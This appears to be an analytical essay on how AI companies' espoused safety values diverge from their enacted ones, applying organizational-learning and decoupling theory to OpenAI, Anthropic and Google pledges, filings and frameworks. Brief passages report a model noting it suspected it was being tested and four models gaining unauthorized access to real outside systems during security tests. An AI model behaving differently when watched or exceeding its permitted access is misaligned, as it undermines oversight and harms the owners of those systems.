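# Espoused and Enacted Safety Values in AI Companies

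## Declared values and values in use

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share. OpenAI said it was merging the team's work into its wider research.

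An organization's espoused values are what it says it cares about, publicly or internally. Its enacted values are the priorities its decisions reveal, especially when two aims conflict. Researchers have studied the gap between the two since the 1970s in schools, hospitals, charities and large corporations, and their concepts apply to AI companies with little adjustment.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what they say about safety appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger threshold. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, and forms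 part of the company's own account of whether it kept the commitments in its framework.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

The usual vocabulary for such gaps comes from Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of organizational behavior, and his co-author Donald Schön. They held that all deliberate behavior rests on a "theory of action." Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational learning II*, give its general form: to bring about consequence C in situation S, take action A. The theory also includes the values that make C worth having and the assumptions about the world that make it plausible that A will lead to C.

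Argyris and Schön distinguish two theories of action that both people and organizations hold. The espoused theory is what they say to explain or justify their conduct. The theory-in-use is implicit in the conduct itself, and an observer has to infer it. Suppose a company says that it protects the public by delaying a release when tests raise doubts about a model. Someone who follows six releases might notice that the delays came only when no competitor was about to launch, and might infer that the company ranks keeping pace above settling doubts. But the same releases could fit another rule, such as delaying only for serious doubts, if the doubts were smaller in the hurried cases. Argyris and Schön treat rival theories-in-use as hypotheses that the observer must test against more conduct, so a single decision is rarely enough to establish a company's "real" values.

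Argyris and Schön argue that a company can have a theory of its own, because a crowd becomes an organization once it has rules for deciding in the group's name, delegating authority and saying who belongs. They locate the theory-in-use in the behavior these rules govern, so it can outlast the people. Over fifty years the United States Army replaces all its personnel and most of its equipment, yet its ways of commanding, promoting and training may stay much the same.

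Espoused theories and theories-in-use often differ even when nobody is lying. Anderson, in *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, retells a case from Argyris's research. A management consultant said that in a disagreement with a client he would first state how he understood it and then agree with the client on what data would resolve it. On a tape of such a disagreement, he pressed his own view and dismissed the client's. Dick and Dalmau, in *Argyris and Schön*, suggest that people miss this in themselves because they judge their own behavior by its intentions and other people's by its results. When one of the two ran a workshop for school principals, the principals readily discussed their failings, but the suggestion that motives such as winning lay behind those failings caused what the account calls a near riot.

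Argyris and Schön sorted theories-in-use into two models. The governing values of Model I are to achieve one's self-defined purpose, to win, to suppress negative feelings and to be rational. People who act on it control the task alone and protect themselves and others without asking. The governing values of Model II are valid information, free and informed choice, and a personal commitment to seeing how the choice works out. As Anderson points out, a person using Model II argues for a position and invites others to challenge it, whereas someone who simply reverses Model I by giving up all control still acts unilaterally. Argyris maintained that nearly everyone he studied espoused Model II but acted on Model I.

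When many people in an organization act on Model I, they produce defensive routines, which are habits and policies that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so keep them from learning. Argyris described an example in strategy+business' *An Interview with Chris Argyris*. Two hundred promising managers at a large company had told consultants that it rewarded covering up difficulties between people. At a later meeting, Argyris openly criticized the chief executive's presentation. During the break, one of the loudest advocates of openness told him privately that the criticism had been inhumane. Argyris asked why he had not said so in the meeting, and the manager replied that this was the culture. The manager had not noticed that he was doing what he condemned. Such routines are hard to change because people can discuss neither the subject nor the fact that it is off limits. Argyris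 and Schön tried to bring them into the open with exercises, including one in which people wrote down what they had said in a difficult conversation beside what they had thought but not said.

An organization can correct an error in two ways. In single-loop learning, it changes what it does but keeps its values, much as a thermostat turns the heating on and off without changing the setting. In double-loop learning, it re-examines the values too. If an AI company's safety tests keep overrunning the launch date, hiring more testers is single-loop learning, while asking why the launch date outranks the tests is double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön also ask why the people who watched a problem grow did not challenge it. They imagine a chief executive who discovers that an innovation needs 275 sign-offs. Cutting the number fixes the inefficiency, but to reach the deeper fault the executive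 has to ask how long everyone had known and what had stopped them from questioning it. Argyris and Schön do not count it as learning when a conflict of values ends because one faction has more power, since neither side comes away understanding the conflict better.

Argyris and Schön's theory has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Lipshitz, in *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception*, found that writers on organizational learning mostly cite Argyris and Schön to support their own arguments, and seldom follow or criticize them. Auqui and Furlan (2023), in *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*, reviewed 128 studies of double-loop learning from 1974 to 2021. Of the 32 that looked for changes in people's conduct or beliefs, two used direct observation. Most of the others relied on questionnaires and interviews, so they collected espoused theory, which Argyris and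 Schön had warned against trusting. One of the two observational studies followed a company through a new process of sustainability reporting and found little evidence that it led to any rethinking of values. Smith (2013), in *Chris Argyris*, observes that most of the research on the two models comes from Argyris and his associates.

So the claim that almost everyone follows Model I deserves considerable caution. The distinction between the two theories of action needs much less support, because it is mainly a guide to where to look. If gaps between what people say and do are as common as Argyris thought, finding one at an AI company does not show that the company is unusually insincere.

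### Schein's three levels

In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984), the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organization's culture into three layers. The surface layer is artifacts, the structures and processes that a visitor can see. The second is espoused values, the goals and strategies that members state. The deepest is underlying assumptions, beliefs so familiar that members no longer notice holding them. He argued that changing the first two layers will not change a culture if the underlying assumptions stay the same.

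In an AI company, a safety team's box on the organization chart is an artifact. The reasons managers give for delaying a model belong to the second layer. An underlying assumption might be that every model the company trains will eventually ship, so a safety finding can change the release date but not the decision to release. Nobody would write this down because it would seem too obvious to state. One way to detect such an assumption is to watch how colleagues treat someone who does not share it. *Levels of culture*, a text on the same layered model of culture, describes colleagues automatically dismissing such a person as a foreigner or as crazy.

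The same text counts published lists of values among the artifacts. A values page shows that someone wrote and approved it, but it does not show whether staff espouse those values, let alone act on them. One can learn this by listening to the reasons staff give each other.

### Two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan looked for the source of the gap outside the organization, whereas Argyris and Schein had looked inside it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe that societies come to expect certain offices, policies and programs of any respectable organization. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with its work. But general rules fit particular work badly, and different audiences expect incompatible things. An organization that enforced all its formal rules and measured the results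 would only make its own inconsistencies public. Instead, it keeps the formal structure and lets daily work depart from it, a practice called decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan list the signs of a decoupled organization. Managers delegate the real activity to professionals without supervising them closely. The organization keeps its goals vague and data on results out of sight. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients, which they can always claim to have done, and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking. None of this requires fraud, and people in a decoupled organization may work hard and in good faith behind the scenes to get good results.

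The theory also predicts that organizations in one industry will resemble each other on paper while differing a good deal in practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework. Once governments and investors expect every serious developer to have a framework, observers can learn little about a developer from the fact that it has one.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining institutional decoupling* describes large American corporations that formally adopted share buyback programs under outside pressure to show control over their managers. Some of the programs remained largely symbolic. A possible example in AI is Google's release of Gemini 2.5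 Pro. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new public model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report and published a model card about three weeks later. A critic could conclude that Google let the policy lapse under pressure to launch. Google said that it regarded the first release as experimental, and on that view the policy did not yet cover it.

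The other form, means–ends decoupling, is harder to spot. The organization carries out its policy, but the policy does little for the goal. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a company can run every test its framework requires, report all the results honestly, and still know too little about how the model will act in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated the effect and still judged the model safer than its predecessors.

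Bromley and Powell think this second form has become more common and more consequential than the first. It is common where the link between an activity and its result is hard to trace, and they expect it to make internal structures more complicated, keep reform going indefinitely, and draw resources away from the core goal. An outsider who only checks whether a company did what it promised will miss all of this. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) therefore urges researchers on corporate responsibility to study what companies' programs achieve, not only whether companies carry them out.

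### Five explanations of a mismatch

Finding a mismatch between a company's declared values and its values in use does not establish the cause, which may be deception, self-deception, a lack of capacity, an open change of mind, or an aspiration the company has not yet reached. From the outside, several of these could explain the mismatch over OpenAI's computing pledge, and each would leave different evidence.

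The shortfall would be deception if the people who made the pledge knew at the time that the company would not keep it, or learned this later and let others go on relying on it. Showing this requires dated evidence of what they knew, such as a budget from before the announcement with no room for the promised share, as well as the shortfall itself. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews with executives and outside stakeholders to study why 17 multinational corporations under the same pressure for social responsibility responded differently. Where outsiders could see little of a firm's internal practice, managers who left a policy unimplemented tended to do so intentionally, according to how they saw their interests. Few outsiders can see how an AI company divides up its chips, which is a reason to look more closely at a shortfall but does not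 prove that any particular company was deceptive.

Leaders who deceive themselves about their commitment to safety sincerely believe that it comes first. They will say so in interviews and in private messages, so a search of their files will seem to clear them. Evidence of self-deception has to come from a pattern of decisions that put other goals ahead of safety, and from what happened when somebody pointed out the pattern. If staff knew for months that the company was falling short of a promise and nobody told the people who had made the promise, a defensive routine is a likely cause.

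A company that lacks capacity wants to keep its word but does not have the money, skills or coordination to do so. Crilly and colleagues also found a version of this, which they called "muddling through". Where outside groups made competing demands and managers disagreed about how to interpret them, local units improvised, and practice unintentionally diverged from policy. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, likewise trace unpracticed policy to a lack of will or of capacity. Telling the two apart requires knowing what resources existed and who got them. Lack of capacity is a fair explanation if every team at OpenAI was short of chips, but if product teams got what they asked for while the safety team did not, the shortage reflected a priority.

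When a company changes its mind about a promise, the order of events matters most. It can honestly drop the promise if it says so before acting against it and gives reasons that outsiders can examine. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate, so the dispute can focus on its reasons. A company that breaks a promise and then quietly edits its web page can no longer explain the breach as a change of mind, whatever its reasons were.

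Calling a declared value an aspiration requires evidence that the company is moving toward it. A researcher first checks the wording of the original statement, since "we aim to" commits a company to less than "we will". The researcher then needs at least two observations some time apart, with interim targets or spending that show progress. A new promise to improve is weak evidence, because Meyer and Rowan list promising reform among the standard ways organizations cope with a structure that does not work. OpenAI's pledge covered four years, so it could be read as an aspiration until the company dissolved the team.

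Several of these can hold at once. Executives do not always act in unison, as Crilly and colleagues stress, and a company's commitments also depend on many other people. The chief executive who announces a commitment may believe in it while the finance department knows there is no money for it and the engineers who were supposed to carry it out have never heard of it.

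## Writing down what a company says

Telling a lie from a change of mind requires knowing exactly what the company said and when, so the work starts with a written list of the company's claims. It is best to finish the list before looking at the company's conduct, because someone who already knows which promises it broke will remember those better than the ones it kept.

### Where the claims are

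Safety frameworks contain the most detailed promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a quick introduction to them by setting clauses from twelve companies' frameworks side by side. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Mission statements and charters are shorter and tend to last longer. Several companies often make pledges to governments in the same words, which makes the companies easy to compare.

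Testimony can be specific. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had spent more than six months evaluating its GPT-4 model before releasing it. Advertising mostly conveys a mood, but in its February 2026 Super Bowl commercials Anthropic promised that its chatbot Claude would not carry advertisements, which any user can check. Recruitment pages are worth saving early because companies take them down once they fill the post. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. False statements in the prospectus can bring legal liability, so lawyers review it line by line.

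### Four kinds of claim

One sentence can contain several claims. Each gets its own line in the record and goes into one of four groups.

Aspirations describe a purpose or a hope. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." No single decision could show that Anthropic had failed to achieve this purpose.

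Descriptions of present practice are easier to test. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic told investors a specialist team analyzes, before each release, whether the model could help cyberattackers. A single release without that analysis would make the statement false. Anthropic also said that its assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model, but because it said "may", it has not committed to doing any of these. Descriptions also go out of date when practices change, even if no one breaks a promise, so it is more important to date them than most other claims.

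When a promise is conditional, the record should include both the condition and who decides whether it has been met. In its framework, which is in METR's collection, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Anthropic's current policy is fairly clear about who decides. Sharma writes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' systems, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect most of the directors, must also approve.

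A promise can include a number and a date and still be hard to check. OpenAI pledged, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the pledge. It did not publish that total, so outsiders could not work out how much it had promised.

For every claim, the record gives the exact wording, the date, the audience, the escape clauses and what would count as a breach. If nobody can describe a breach, the claim is an aspiration, even if it is firmly worded. Escape clauses are often single words. xAI's framework covers procedures that the company "may utilize". Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses its threshold, and OpenAI promises not to deploy certain models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Unless the framework defines these words elsewhere, the company decides what is appropriate or sufficient.

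### A clause from OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. One passage concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions, and it promised to help a suitable rival that was about to get there first. An entry for the promise might look like this:

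| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" |
| Date | April 2018 |
| Audience | The general public, including staff and possible recruits |
| Kind of claim | Conditional promise |
| Condition | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does |
| Escape clauses | OpenAI will settle the details in "case-by-case agreements"; the Charter names no judge of the rival's values or progress |
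| Breach | OpenAI accepts that a rival meets the condition, and goes on competing without offering help |

Deciding what would count as a breach took the most thought. OpenAI competes hard with Anthropic and Google, but this breaks its promise only if one of them meets the Charter's condition. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be", and it doesn't specify whose estimate of that chance would count.

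On this reading, OpenAI can avoid a breach by never acknowledging that a rival qualifies. A stricter reader could let outside experts judge whether a rival qualifies. This is defensible, but the record should mark it as the reader's own interpretation, because the Charter does not provide for it. The promise is weak, but an employee or a journalist could still put it to good use by asking OpenAI's leaders which rivals, if any, they consider value-aligned and safety-conscious.

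### OpenAI's changing mission

At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its Charter, it described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has also described its mission in the tax returns that American nonprofits file each year. In the return for 2016, it said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it left this out of the return for 2018. In the return for 2023, it described the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", again unconstrained by a need for financial return. In the return for 2024, it dropped both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

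The new sentence, without "safely", was the one OpenAI had used in its Charter since 2018, beside a whole section on long-term safety, so the company may simply have been matching its tax return to its public wording. It may also have wanted to remove an awkward line about money while it was restructuring to raise capital. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its reorganized business would have the same mission. Critics took the loss of "safely" as an admission that OpenAI cared less about safety, but the filings show only when the wording changed, not why. A fair record should compare each document with earlier ones of the same kind, whether tax returns or charters, before calling anything a deletion.

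### What Anthropic tells the public and its investors

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed. According to the website The State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. That week, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would word such a risk for investors.

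Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Where Hubinger had used "we believe", the filing attributes the concerns to unnamed people. The sentence gives no probability, and it makes the danger depend on someone neglecting the safeguards. Elsewhere in the filing, though, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them.

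Hubinger was not speaking for the company, so its chief executive makes a better comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But in the 2023 podcast interview where Amodei gave that range, he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, which need not mean extinction. Even in his original wording, the estimate is far blunter than anything in the sentence for investors.

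Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about how frank it is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found it "unusually candid". Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and Anthropic disclosed there that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus muted. Mowshowitz complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company described AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the risks to everyone else.

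The word count is poor evidence of candor, since a company protects itself by listing every risk it can think of. The disclosed break-ins are much better evidence, because they are specific and embarrassing. Mowshowitz is right about the grammar of the main sentence, though the reason for it may be legal caution more than a wish to reassure. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The company also gave investors unwelcome news. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it warned that its positions on safety could provoke the government, and that it expected to keep speaking out.

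The two audiences also heard different things about slowing down. In September, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. Huamani reports that on the day trading began, Amodei told the business channel CNBC that AI progress was like getting a car that could do 200 miles an hour after driving at 60, and that Anthropic had in effect said, "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour". By his own figures, that is still 50 percent faster than before, so it would be a mistake to record the remark as a promise to slow down.

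In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for over a month to guard better against theft. Yet Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out most slowing unless the whole industry joins in. This is compatible with the September call, which was also addressed to the industry, but a member of the public who had heard only the call could easily have expected Anthropic to slow down first.

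### Counting words

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, collected what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts year by year, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages about ethics. Only 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024 the web articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics seven times.

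The contrast between web articles and research papers shows that OpenAI's vocabulary varied with its audience. The yearly totals are harder to interpret because they also rise when a company publishes more. Counts of a single word can mislead too. Use of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, but mostly as a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", using ethical talk as cover, but their data cannot establish this because they did not compare the talk with what OpenAI did. They leave that comparison to future research.

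A smaller study has the same problem. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) summarizes work by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They read the companies' websites and technical documents and questioned the chatbots. Only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or anything similar on their websites. Such concepts made up 0.004% of the words in the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

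That number is striking, but an engineer can describe a thorough safety test without writing "responsible" or "fairness". The university's summary also concludes from the chatbots' vague answers about fairness and democratic values that these principles played no part in training, but the answers are weak evidence for that. Most of the study compares one kind of company language with another, despite the "reality" in its title. Counts like these can help a researcher find documents worth reading closely, but the researcher still has to read them to list the company's claims.

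### Mistakes to avoid

The most common mistake is to quote a slogan as a promise. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei, before ringing the opening bell on the stock exchange, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start. If a critic treats this as a commitment and accuses Anthropic of breaking it, Anthropic can answer that it made no specific promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that he also said business and political pressure would not set the pace of development. That is closer to a promise, but an outsider would need to know why the company made each decision to check it.

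Footnotes and preambles cause the opposite problem, because a firm promise may have an exception there that few people read. In version 2 of its safety framework, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would require at each danger threshold. A footnote added that it might lower them if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. The companies that made pledges at the White House in July 2023 applied their model-specific pledges only to models more powerful than any then released, so a cheaper, weaker model was never covered. Software that removes this text will miss such exceptions. Wilfley and colleagues removed footnotes from the web articles, which was reasonable for counting themes but would not work for listing promises.

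The third trap is relying on an old version of a document. METR's December 2025 comparison lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which was then current and included conditions for halting development. Someone who relied on the comparison in late 2026 could credit Anthropic with a pause commitment that the company had since dropped. Companies can also change how they label a document. Using the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "safety and alignment" and later under "safety" alone. A record of what a company says should therefore include dated copies of its pages. It should also keep superseded promises, with the dates they began and ended, because a decision made in 2025 has to be judged by the promises in force that year.

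## What advertised values predict about a company

Researchers have mostly found that a company's general statements of values, such as a web page that praises integrity, predict very little. They compared the statements with employees' opinions, financial results and legal records, mainly at large American companies.

### Company websites and employees' opinions

In *The Value of Corporate Values*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) sorted the values advertised on the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, into nine groups. About 80% of the companies advertised innovation. About 70% advertised integrity, and a similar share advertised respect. The economists then obtained surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm that ranks employers, in which employees anonymously rate statements such as "This is a physically safe place to work".

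For the 197 companies in both sets of data, Guiso and colleagues calculated the correlation between advertising a value and the employees' score for it. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no match. They found −0.02 for integrity, 0.03 for respect and −0.01 for safety. The highest of the nine correlations was 0.12, for teamwork. Managers' answers matched the websites no better than other employees' did.

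The main weakness is the survey. Companies apply to take part, so those that neglect their staff are probably rare in the data. Employees who like their employer also tend to rate it highly on everything, and each value's score correlated at 0.83 or higher with the overall rating of the company. The survey therefore measures general contentment much better than it separates values such as respect and teamwork, which makes it hard to find a match with any single advertised value.

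Sull, Turconi and Sull (2020), in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, reached much the same result with different data. They compared large companies' official values with anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Companies that emphasized a value did not get noticeably better reviews on that value, and for some values the correlation was slightly negative. Employees choose whether to post a review, so the reviewers may not be typical of the staff.

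Advertised values also predict little about how a business performs. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found no link between advertised values and profits, stock market valuation or class-action lawsuits. The one exception was that companies advertising integrity had more satisfied customers. The 2015 version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, kept the conclusion that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant".

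Employees' opinions of their managers predicted company performance better than advertised values did. The economists averaged employees' responses to the statement "Management's actions match its words", which describes a quality other researchers call behavioral integrity. When this score was one standard deviation higher, a company's market value relative to its assets was 0.19 to 0.47 standard deviations higher, depending on the statistical controls. Employees of a successful company may simply think better of its managers, so this correlation does not show that integrity raises market value.

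Guiso and colleagues also found that companies listed on the stock exchange scored lower on integrity than similar private ones. But they had surveys from before and after a listing for only two companies, and the score fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other. The finding therefore does not show that an AI company's integrity will decline once it lists its shares.

### Ethical language and legal trouble

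A company's talk of ethics may even be a bad sign. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009) searched the annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2006 for ethics-related terms. Companies that used the terms were more likely to be "sin" stocks (typically tobacco, alcohol and gambling firms), face class actions and score poorly on measures of corporate governance. Loughran and colleagues infer that managers who portray their firm as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public.

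That inference goes beyond what the correlation shows. A company under attack has more reason to write about ethics, whether to answer its critics or to describe a lawsuit. A class action is also only an accusation, and it may be unfounded. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose product frightens people will write more about safety than a furniture maker, however sincere either is. According to the Mendoza College of Business, where Loughran teaches, a later study of ethics documents from S&P 500 firms found that their language had become increasingly moral as public scrutiny grew.

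Employees' opinions seem to be a better warning of misconduct than advertised values. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) used Glassdoor ratings from 2008 to 2015, with 14,282 yearly observations of companies. Companies with lower ratings for "culture and values" were more likely to face securities class actions and fraud cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some employees may have lowered their ratings because they already knew of the trouble, but such ratings are still useful to outsiders.

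### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared that companies should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. The heads of 181 companies signed the declaration. Signing was voluntary, so researchers could compare the signatories with companies that had not signed. Two teams did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

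*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, growth, debt and foreign sales. It measured conduct by penalties for breaking federal rules. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a violation of any kind, 14.3 points more likely to have a labor violation and 10.8 points more likely to have an environmental one. They did not improve relative to the other companies after signing. But the study followed them for only two years, both disrupted by the pandemic, and even after the weighting, the signatories may have had more factories and warehouses for inspectors to visit.

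Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, compared signatories with other companies using ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of environmental, social and governance performance. Signatories scored higher on six of seven measures in 2019 and again in 2021. Signing predicted improvement on only two, the treatment of communities and of employees, and the result for employees was fragile. Signatories were also just under two percentage points more likely to pull out of Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

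The two teams disagree mainly about what counts as conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores, but their earlier research showed that these scores depend on how much a company discloses, not on its emissions or legal record. If that is right, Dammann and Lawrence have largely shown that companies that present themselves well in one place also present themselves well elsewhere. Leaving Russia is a real decision, but their analysis does not control for whether a company had business there to give up, and the large multinationals that signed were more likely to have had it. The penalties are better evidence of conduct, at least toward workers and the environment.

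Dammann and Lawrence also argue on theoretical grounds that signing should be informative because it is a costly signal, meaning an action that would be too damaging for an insincere company to imitate. An executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shaming, and insincere executives are more likely to mistreat workers after signing. The argument works only if somebody notices the breach and punishes the company for it. It also suggests that the first signatories should have been the best companies, since they signed before they could see how the public would react. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found instead that the original signatories had worse records than their peers. The 59 companies that joined later did not differ from companies that never signed, though 59 is too few for a strong test.

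Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier research showing that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards to approve the statement. An AI company's employees or investors can find out whether its board was asked to approve a safety pledge. If it wasn't, the pledge probably did not change the company's plans.

### Why the correlations are so low

A value that every company claims does not help anyone tell the companies apart, and neither does a safety framework that every developer publishes. This cannot fully explain Guiso and colleagues' findings, because only 28% of the 197 companies they studied advertised safety, leaving many others for comparison.

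Imprecise measurement also pushes correlations toward zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than random. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.26 would appear as 0.13. With 197 companies, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about 0.14 either way, so the correlation of −0.01 for safety does not rule out a modest real link. Guiso and colleagues reply that their data are not pure noise, since companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation. This is a fair answer, but the data could still contain a lot of noise.

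Companies may also advertise what they lack. Guiso and colleagues suggest that BP, which had caused an enormous oil spill in 2010, advertised safety to cover up a poor record. They offer no evidence of BP's motives, and BP said after the spill that it was reforming how it managed safety. If half the companies advertising safety were unusually safe and the other half had just had an accident, their average safety record would look ordinary. The correlation between advertising safety and being safe would then be near zero, even though each company had a definite reason for its statement.

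A company may also choose which values to advertise for commercial reasons. It can have strong teamwork but leave teamwork off its website because customers do not care about it.

So a low correlation does not show that companies are insincere. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones publish a commitment to safety. A reader who thought a company 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only about 51% on finding a commitment, because most insincere companies publish one too. If the reader looked and found none, the estimate should drop to about 33%. When nearly every company publishes a commitment, a missing one can be more informative than a published one, and a values page on its own deserves almost no weight for or against a company.

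### How values can guide conduct

None of these studies shows that values are useless inside a company. Guiso and colleagues explain how they could work, with the example of a company known for excellent customer service. Staff can save effort by serving a customer slightly less well, and managers can rarely prove it. If the company treats service as a value that nobody may trade against profit, it attracts people who care about service. Colleagues can also shun someone who doesn't, even where no court would find a breach of contract. This works only if senior managers follow the value too. In an AI company, such a value would matter when an engineer sees a strange test result the night before a launch and no rule covers it.

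Some evidence for this view comes from two studies cited by Raghunandan and Rajgopal. In a large survey of executives by Graham, Grennan, Harvey and Rajgopal (2022), companies whose daily norms matched their stated values were also more productive, innovative and ethical, but the executives were judging their own companies. Chava, Du and Malakar (2021) found that companies that discussed environmental topics more in calls with financial analysts later released fewer toxic substances. Executives often answer questions on these calls, so they have less room for a prepared message than they do on a website. An AI company's answers to detailed questions about safety may likewise deserve more weight than its values page.

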